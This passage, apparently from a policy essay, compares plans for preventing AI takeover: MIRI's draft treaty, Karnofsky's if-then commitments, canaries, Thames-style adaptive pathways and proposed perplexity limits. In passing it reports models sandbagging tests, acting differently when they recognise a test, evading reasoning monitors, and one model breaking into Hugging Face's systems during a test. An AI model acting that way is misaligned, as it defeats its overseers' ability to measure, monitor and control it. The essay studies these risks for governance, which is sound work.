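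The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree on methods that work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. These conditions are sensible, but none is yet precise enough for a government to know whether it has been met. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

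The agreement has no real backup. Scher and colleagues say that if leaders feared a secret project elsewhere, they might have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would then be choosing between two outcomes the agreement is meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will to adopt the agreement is also lacking. They outline a gradual approach in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept verified limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that an alarming crisis or near miss, public pressure, or better understanding among policymakers might bring about rapid action. So it might take a warning shot to get countries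 to sign the agreement, even though it could operate without one.

### Other plans for AI

*A Narrow Path* is a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass their own laws and set up new institutions, then build international ones to stop rivalry or rogue projects from undoing the work. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the national measures include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on abilities that might lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it would not use forbidden abilities. This requirement addresses the danger more directly than counting computing operations does, but it depends on tests that reliably show what an AI will do.

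Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) resembles the MIRI draft more closely. An international agency would set limits on computation and lower them as training methods improved. Chips would report how much computation they performed. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for remote monitoring, because their owners could probably bypass the monitoring. They want inspectors on site until better hardware exists, and they consider two to five years the most relevant estimate for developing that hardware.

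Another proposal, unrelated to Turchin's, is also called Plan A. It sets out a course for each year up to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally. According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, the world would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown, with open research and several countries and companies near the frontier. Assuming a wise American government is a reasonable way to find out what such a government should do, but it leaves out how to get someone to carry out the plan, a problem Turchin could not solve either.

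Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises a developer that could begin at once. This imaginary, responsible developer, called Magma, is close to the frontier in early 2025 and cares only about preventing a takeover by AI or by people using it. Clymer's first recommendation is almost the opposite of MIRI's. Until AI makes AI software research at least three times faster, Magma should improve its systems about as quickly as it can. Meanwhile, it should spend most of its safety budget preparing for later dangers by raising awareness, getting ready to use AI for safety research and developing extreme security.

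Clymer reasons that systems at this stage probably pose little extreme risk, and that rivals are unlikely to slow down just because Magma does. By staying near the front, Magma gains money, influence and better AI to help with safety research. After the threefold speed-up, it could hand its research to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff. It could join other developers in a pause of more than about four months, which Clymer would prefer if it were possible. Or it could slow down alone and let rivals overtake it, partly to make its warnings more credible.

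Clymer finds it difficult to give rules for choosing among these, so the plan is less definite about the period when the danger is high than about the years when it is low. The plan is also weak as general advice, because if every leading company thinks it is Magma, they will all race. Clymer calls it a rough playbook that is not meant to be enforceable, and a conscientious company might well find it more useful than an unsigned treaty.

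The four most detailed schemes compare as follows.

| Part of a plan | Turchin's Plans A–C | Off Switch and Halt | MIRI's draft agreement | Clymer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | Human extinction | Catastrophe from AI | Superintelligence | Takeover by AI or people |
| Blocked step | Varies by threat | Not yet defined | Large training runs and some research | None |
| Whom it binds | Humanity in general | Eventually every country | Members, with pressure or force against others | One willing company |
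| Who acts | Open | Open | United States and China, with a technical body | The company |
| Means built beforehand | In outline | The core of the proposal, but unfinished | Chip register and monitored sites | Security and safety research |
| Verification | In outline | Mostly open | Inspectors, sensors, spies and whistleblowers | Open |
| Enforcement | Open | Open | Sanctions up to military strikes | None |
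| Ending or loosening | Almost no risk remains | Confidence that progress is safe | Suggested conditions, without measures | Three end points, with no rule for choosing |
| Backup | Refuges, then records | Emergency response, still to be designed | None | Let rivals overtake it |

The draft agreement fills in the most cells. This detail lets a reader check whether its parts work together, but it doesn't make the agreement the plan most likely to succeed.

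### An undeclared training run

Suppose a member of the agreement notices that a disused aluminium smelter in another member country is drawing power again. The first country's intelligence service concludes that 10,000 H100s inside have just begun to train an undeclared AI. Neither country is the United States or China.

If the smelter were on its own territory, the state would have to report the run to the technical body and stop it. Since it is abroad, the state reports what it has found and formally notifies its neighbour, copying the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The neighbour has 36 hours to acknowledge the message. By the end of that period the run has passed 10²⁴ operations, which takes 10,000 H100s only about 28 hours.

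The neighbour has five days from the notification to explain itself. On the fifth day it replies that the computers are for weather forecasting. The first state doesn't believe this and requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States and China must both agree to the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. Suppose they agree within the hour.

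The neighbour must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both countries must approve the inspectors first, which is quick only if the technical body already has a list of acceptable names. The inspectors enter the smelter on the sixth day and find the chips. The run has now used about five times the prohibited amount of computation.

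The Council can order closer monitoring, make the neighbour give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes. A state that uses Protective Actions must try to limit harm to civilians and must stop once the threat has gone. As soon as security permits, it must also publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

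How much the six days matter depends on the cluster's size. The table below uses the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Operations after six days | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 5 × 10²⁵ | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 5 × 10²⁴ | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 5 × 10²³ | Unclear |
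| 100 | 117 days | 5 × 10²² | Perhaps with great difficulty |

Passing 10²⁴ operations would violate the limit but would not in itself be a catastrophe. The limit is well below the level that Scher and colleagues expected to be dangerous in 2025, so states would probably still have some time to respond. Faster clusters are also harder to hide. But a six-day procedure is too slow for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which could do far more computation in that time than the first GPT-4-class models, which passed 10²⁵ operations, were known to need for training.

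The state could request an inspection immediately instead of waiting for an explanation, which might reduce the delay to little more than a day. If it had credible evidence and thought there was no time to wait, it could take Protective Actions without asking the Council first. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but a frightened government would have good reason not to wait if the largest clusters were involved.

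The procedure works worst against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. If the smelter were in China, China would have to consent to the inspection and then to any finding that it had broken the agreement, and the same is true of the United States. Each country would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body knew, so it might well detect a violation by the other. But if the suspect blocked the Council from acting, the other country would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and an attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

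The draft also covers chips in much more detail than the model trained on them. Stopping the run does not remove copies already sent elsewhere, and the draft has no explicit procedure for finding and deleting them. Scher and colleagues recognise the underlying problem and argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. Afterwards, they argue, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more invasive monitoring.

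### What the inspectors watch

Nobody in this case had to judge whether the AI in the smelter was dangerous, because the agreement prohibited the run regardless of the AI's abilities or goals. The states still needed signs, people to detect them and institutions to respond, which are all parts of a warning system. Under a fixed plan, people watch for breaches of the rules instead of early signs of danger.

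For AI this is a considerable advantage, because a misaligned system might behave well during tests, but a large data centre is harder to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. A state may try to conceal the site, but it still has to buy chips and employ technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

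The response can also grow with the evidence. Sending inspectors to a real aluminium smelter by mistake wastes some time and is embarrassing, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough to justify a visit. Bombing it could start a war, so that would require stronger evidence. A single siren forces officials to choose one threshold for every response. Inspectors can check a doubtful sign before anybody takes a drastic step, if there is time.

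Compliance doesn't guarantee safety, because someone could discover a training method that makes small runs dangerous even if every country obeys the limits. Scher and colleagues note that such breakthroughs may come with little warning. They cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Their technical body would therefore also monitor for danger as a backup, by testing models trained within the limits. It would pause runs that showed worrying abilities or behaviour, and revise the limits if necessary.

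Planners who watch for violations also have some control over their lead time, unlike earthquake forecasters. That lead time depends on what arms-control specialists call breakout time, the period between a country's decision to cheat and its success. If governments left the world's AI chips in place under supervision, a country that seized its own data centres might need very little time. If they dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding could take a decade or more. Governments could choose to get more notice this way, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because it would also take away the AI services that people already use.

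## The case for monitoring with responses agreed in advance

A cap on computing power has drawbacks from the day it starts, even if the models it blocks would have been safe. Many people who worry about AI takeover would rather let development continue, test new models for dangerous abilities, and decide in advance what a developer must do if a model has one. They accept that a warning will probably be wasted if people start debating the response only after the warning arrives, so they want to have that debate before anyone knows which company will have to stop.

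### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

An AI developer can promise in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced this idea in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on it with METR, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy think tank.

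Karnofsky's main example is an AI that advises people on making weapons. Some chemical and biological weapons can be made without a large budget or rare materials, but making them takes expertise that few people have, and very few of those people want to use it for murder. A model that could stand in for an expert would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model.

The first step is to describe a dangerous ability precisely enough to test for it. Karnofsky imagines an attacker who has a college education but no relevant experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the ability if its advice would give this attacker a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

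The developer then has to find out whether its model can do this. Ideally, it would give the model to a group of such people, tell them to build the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment safely, but researchers can use a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems. They can also have a human expert stand in for the AI over chat, see where novices need the most help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The easiest method, and the most common one when Karnofsky wrote, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology. A model that fails the quiz is probably a poor adviser, but one that passes might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

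Next, the developer names the protections. Karnofsky asks that determined users reliably fail to get the advice from the model, and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second protection is necessary because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. To check the first, a separate team tries to extract the advice and approves the protections only if it cannot.

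Finally, a developer that can't provide both protections must not release or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development when tests show that a model is close to having the ability.

Karnofsky doesn't want to handle every danger this way. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he looks for abilities that could cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage even after people respond, and that need protections which are hard to prepare. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates are two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons, two kinds of help with cyberattacks, much cheaper mass persuasion, and the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

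The last of these matters most for takeover. All six are abilities, which is useful when nobody can reliably tell what goals a model has. If a model could seize power, a developer can require protections against it without first proving that the model wants to. However, a model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Why the threshold is below the danger

Karnofsky wants the response to begin when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. Tests are usually easier than the real task. Models improve between tests, people may later get more out of a model by giving it better instructions or tools, and protections take time to install.

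The margin has to cover any improvement a model could make before the protections are in place. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores D points on a test of some ability. Models improve by at most g points a month, the developer tests every T months, and it needs R months to install the protections. In the worst case, a model scores just below the threshold on one test, then improves for T months before the next test and for another R months while the developer installs the protections. The threshold therefore has to be no higher than D − g × (T + R).

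If D is 80, g is 4, T is 3 and R is 2, the threshold should be 60. Other values give very different answers.

| Points gained per month | Months between tests | Months to install protections | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 68 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 28 |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the margin has to double too, but a developer can make up most of the difference by testing monthly. Frequent testing helps much less if the protections take a year to put in place. Even with continuous testing, the threshold would have to be 32. If today's models score 35, the developer should already have started work on the protections. An if-then commitment with a slow enough response is therefore hard to distinguish from a fixed plan.

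If the developer stops improving the model as soon as it crosses the threshold, the margin has to cover only the months between tests, not the time it takes to put the protections in place. With quarterly tests, the threshold can then be 68 even if the protections take a year. But rivals keep improving their models during the pause.

Real abilities may also improve in jumps. A model that gained 30 points between two tests could go from just under a threshold of 60 to well past the dangerous level with no warning.

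Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning. The company sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for the existing margin, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold. These measures account for the time between tests. Google DeepMind relies mainly on holding back the release to allow time to build protections.

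### Canaries

Some responses take years, so waiting to test a nearly finished model leaves too little time for them. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find earlier warning signs. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground because bad air would affect the birds first.

Researchers using the method choose a future change, such as AI that can do most human work. They ask experts which advances would have to come first, and draw a map with an arrow from each advance to the others it would make possible. An advance with many outgoing arrows is a canary, since several others may follow soon after.

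Cremer and Whittlestone drew one such map of progress towards high-level machine intelligence. One of its canaries was "flexible memory", the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. They thought it would help AI systems learn from changing data, keep learning over time, and revise conclusions in the light of new information. If a laboratory achieved it, governments would have reason to expect those advances and to start preparing.

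A map like this is a set of guesses by experts, and it can be hard to tell when a canary has arrived. Another canary Cremer and Whittlestone identified was the ability to represent information as separate, abstract parts, which they thought would support mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become very good at mathematics, but researchers still disagree about how far they represent information in this way, so this canary may have arrived without agreement that it has. Before people could promise to act on a canary, they would have to turn it into a test with a score. Even without such a test, a canary can help a government decide when to begin slow preparations, for which a false alarm does fairly little harm.

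### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and has since changed it several times. Google DeepMind published four versions of its policy between May 2024 and April 2026. The most recent version differs in several ways from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

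| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Tracked (significant harm) and Critical (severe harm) | High (more of an existing danger) and Critical (a new kind of danger) |
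| Highest threshold for AI research | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Response at that threshold | Very strong security, if the whole field adopts it, and a review before release or risky internal use | Halt further development until the company has specified good enough safeguards |
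| If a rival has weaker protections | The company may accept more risk from its own model | The company may relax its safeguards, but must say so and stay safer than the rival |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far below extinction, which leaves some extra margin if AI becomes able to cause smaller disasters before larger ones.

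The promises are vaguer for the abilities most closely connected with takeover. Google DeepMind tracks a level at which a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might seriously undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, the company assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk unacceptable. OpenAI has a separate group of abilities for further research, which includes self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately failing tests. It says these abilities don't yet meet its criteria for full thresholds, which include the company being able to measure them.

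OpenAI and Google DeepMind largely judge themselves. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that version as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders.

### Why people might agree to this

An if-then commitment is cheap as long as the danger remains remote. Suppose protections cost $10 billion and testing costs $50 million a year. A sceptic who sees a 2 percent chance that models will reach the threshold within five years expects to pay $250 million for tests and $200 million for protections. A fixed plan requiring the protections now would cost the full $10 billion, which the sceptic would almost certainly consider a waste. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance expects the commitment to cost nearly as much as the fixed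 plan, but also expects it to deliver the protections.

The two of them can therefore sign the same promise without agreeing on the odds, which Karnofsky considers one of its main benefits. The MIRI draft lacks this advantage, because governments would probably sign it only if they already believed the danger was serious.

The compromise requires both sides to trust the test. Someone who expects a dangerous model to pass every test gets very little from the compromise, and Karnofsky concedes that the approach probably can't be cautious enough for some people who think the risk is huge and imminent. A sceptic who signed because the promise seemed unlikely to take effect has a motive to dispute any result that triggers it. The more precisely people define the threshold in advance, the harder the result is to dispute.

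Developers can also get better at keeping these commitments. Bostrom is right that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe by going through it, but a company can practise on lesser dangers. It can find out which tests are useless and which safeguards users can bypass, then fix them before a more dangerous model arrives. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for its next threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and that it is applying the same principle to more serious cyber abilities.

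Practice also shows how much computation monitoring takes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computation for the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of what it uses to run the monitored models, which gives regulators a starting figure when deciding whether to require such monitoring. But practising at thresholds where safeguards already exist doesn't show whether a company would stop for a long time if it had no safeguards.

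Some of the preparation is useful even if the developer chose the wrong threshold. Strong security for model weights, for example, would help against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of. Karnofsky responds to people who want better evidence before anyone makes commitments by pointing out that AI companies don't wait for a consensus before building more powerful systems. They therefore have no good reason to wait for one before committing to protections.

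### When nobody knows what to promise

Critics object that a threshold without an agreed protection is only an alarm. Developers can describe what would protect people from a model that helps terrorists much more easily than what would protect them from a misaligned system more capable than its developers. Karnofsky's list of protections includes "assurance against rogue AI", ideally a plan that most alignment researchers would accept, but he says it isn't clear how or when anyone will be able to provide it. Google DeepMind says it may choose specific protections only once a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always predict what will be appropriate. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI mostly doesn't state how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

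Defenders can reply that the developer has promised not to go ahead until it knows how to make the model safe, which gives it a strong commercial reason to look for protections before it needs them. A developer that took this promise literally might have to stop for years, much as it would under the Halt that Barnett and Scher propose.

OpenAI faced a choice like this in August 2026. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and continued other work on the model.

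On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

This gives some support to if-then commitments. OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Karnofsky recommends, and delayed a valuable product while it added protections. Besides pausing some of the Astra work, for two weeks it stopped training the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. The threshold therefore led to action as well as a warning. But OpenAI was still working out what a Critical-level model required after it suspected that it had one, and then decided for itself that it had done enough. Less than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the release. This shows that a company will accept a short delay when it expects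 to find adequate safeguards quickly, but it is weak evidence that one would wait for years.

The margin had also been too small. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when another of its models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two-week pause followed this incident. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

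A safeguard that worked for one model may be less reliable for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respects security limits better than the previous model, but can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to. A promise to use a particular method can therefore become outdated.

OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) before continuing it. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Such a rule would apply to every one of these runs, whether or not a test had shown a dangerous ability.

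Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough. He thought companies should try them out first, and governments could then turn the ones that worked into regulation, possibly from about 2026. He also warned that if AI progressed very quickly, the method might not be ready in time. Some legal requirements now exist. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

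Competitors that have made no commitment are a harder problem. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a developer from its promise if such a competitor was close to building a more capable model. A company may have good reasons to want this, since stopping alone could give a less careful developer the lead. But the clause would let developers continue in the kind of race where a pause is most valuable. National law could bind every developer in one country, but binding the rest would take an international agreement, which governments would have to negotiate before the test result arrived.

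## Plans that change with the evidence, layered defences and resilience

People who make if-then commitments must choose thresholds and responses before they know much about the danger. If they choose badly, they must follow a mistaken rule or renegotiate it in a crisis. Engineers who protect cities from the sea have a similar difficulty, because their walls take decades to build and nobody knows how far the sea will rise in that time. Some of them now prepare several responses, carry out the first, and agree in advance how to decide when to move to the next.

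### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Warren Walker and colleagues set out this method, "dynamic adaptive policy pathways", in 2013. Planners begin with an objective, such as keeping the chance of a flood below one in a thousand a year, and list actions that would achieve it. For each action, they work out the conditions in which it would no longer meet the objective, which they call its tipping point. A wall built for half a metre of sea level rise reaches its tipping point at half a metre, whether that happens in 2060 or 2110, so planners don't have to predict the date.

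They then draw the possible sequences of actions like an underground railway map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations along the way where people can change to another line. Some choices rule out later changes. For example, if a council lets developers build on the only land suitable for storing floodwater, later planners can't switch to storage. A good first action works for now and keeps useful alternatives open, even if another action would be slightly cheaper.

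Finally, the planners choose signposts, which are the quantities they will monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they will start the next action. Like a threshold for an AI model, a trigger has to leave time for the response. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years, work has to start while the sea is 15 centimetres below the highest level the old barrier can handle.

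### The Thames plan

London had a plan of this kind by 2012, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes it as a frontrunner of the approach. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and covers homes worth £321 billion, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency updates the plan every ten years and, every five years, checks indicators including sea level, the condition of the flood walls and the number of people living behind them.

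The agency's largest decision is what to do with the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that closes against high tides. It has to choose an option by 2040 and have it in place by 2070. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four options: improve the barrier, improve it and add places to store floodwater, build a new one, or build a new one with locks so that boats can still pass when it closes often.

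Smaller steps have their own triggers. Downstream of the barrier, the first stage is to raise the defences by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place. Its threshold is based on an estimate of the water level at Southend, near the river's mouth, that the sea has a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding in any year. The threshold is reached when that estimate passes 5.24 metres above the national reference height, which can happen in a year with no floods.

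The first ten-year review found that the sea was rising about as fast as the plan had anticipated, so the agency kept the 2070 date (*Tackling tidal flood risk*, 2023). But it changed the schedule for other work. One of its directors says that raising the defences has to start about 15 years earlier than planned (Marine Industry News, *Thames Estuary flood defence work pulled forward because of climate change*).

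Higher walls also allow more time to decide what to do about the barrier. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that very frequent closures would interfere with maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. With higher walls upstream, the agency can let higher tides through instead of closing the barrier. It also intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods from 2035, and its *What needs to be done across the estuary* says this should prolong the barrier's life.

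Some experts think the plan waits too long. In *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the plan's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that it took 31 years after the 1953 flood to build the barrier. If a replacement took as long after a decision in 2040, it would be ready in 2071. Another expert in the same article is fairly confident that the barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 with help from other measures, which would leave only 10 to 20 years after that decision to build a replacement. The agency replies that it has used a high scenario for sea level rise and will reappraise the options before its 2030 review.

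### Without a slow tide

The Thames planners have advantages that people trying to prevent an AI takeover lack. They can measure the sea accurately, and they know that a street floods when the water rises above the wall. *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* could therefore cover the period to 2300 and identify two later thresholds. At the first, engineers have to add pumps alongside a movable barrier to drain the river. At the second, they can prevent flooding only by closing the barrier permanently and pumping out the river's entire flow.

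Nobody can draw a map like that for AI, because nobody knows which measurement corresponds to the water level or how high it can go before the defences fail. Measuring the sea doesn't affect it, whereas developers can improve a test score without making a model safer, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If the Thames planners set a trigger too high, the city can rebuild after the flood, but an AI takeover might be permanent.

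Other parts of the method are easier to borrow. Governments can prepare several responses and protect the options they may need later, much as Barnett and Scher propose with their Off Switch. They can also set deadlines for decisions. London has to choose its barrier option by 2040 even if the gauges show nothing alarming. A government could likewise cap the computation used for AI training until 2028 and require a new decision then. If it feared a danger that gives no warning, it could also specify that the cap stays in place if nobody can agree.

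### Limits that rise with safeguards

OpenAI recently proposed something that might serve as a tide gauge for AI. As a language model reads text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gives the correct token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

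Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict a very large dataset, and that other methods mainly put that learning to use. If he is right, a fall in perplexity could signal new abilities before anyone can identify or test for them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity (the loss) is between about 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

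In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people should rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

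*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That would be a fair description if each company could decide for itself when its safeguards were sufficient.

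With an outside judge, though, the proposal would be stricter than most if-then commitments. A developer would have to stop at an agreed level until it could show that going further was safe, even if no test had found anything wrong. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Taleb and colleagues recommend.

AI progress can also change speed very suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Until early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Models would have taken eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. If sea-level rise accelerated as much,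 from 5 to 35 millimetres a year, builders of a barrier that takes 30 years to complete would have to start when the sea was more than a metre below the limit, instead of 15 centimetres.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. His examples, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), are older OpenAI models scored on a general index of ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit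 on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

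*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating. A very capable model could work without ever using the letter Z, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained one. Auditors would easily notice that, though they might miss subtler tricks. A more serious worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, they could use all of those discoveries at once, and AI would advance very quickly, whereas a sea wall doesn't make the sea rise faster later.

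Larsen and colleagues also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still more capable systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and create a standard that people could improve. They would prefer it to include restrictions on research into training methods, as the MIRI draft does.

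Comparing companies fairly also takes some care. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5, and the second appears much closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per letter would remove the distortion. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

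### Amodei's principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would control the pace of AI by law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI

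Unlike MIRI, he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes developers can make it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This if-then promise depends on a change in the company's own beliefs rather than on a measured threshold.

Amodei also rejects the comparison with rolling dice, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careless developers can make things much worse but doubts that careful practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He does agree with Amodei that American states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

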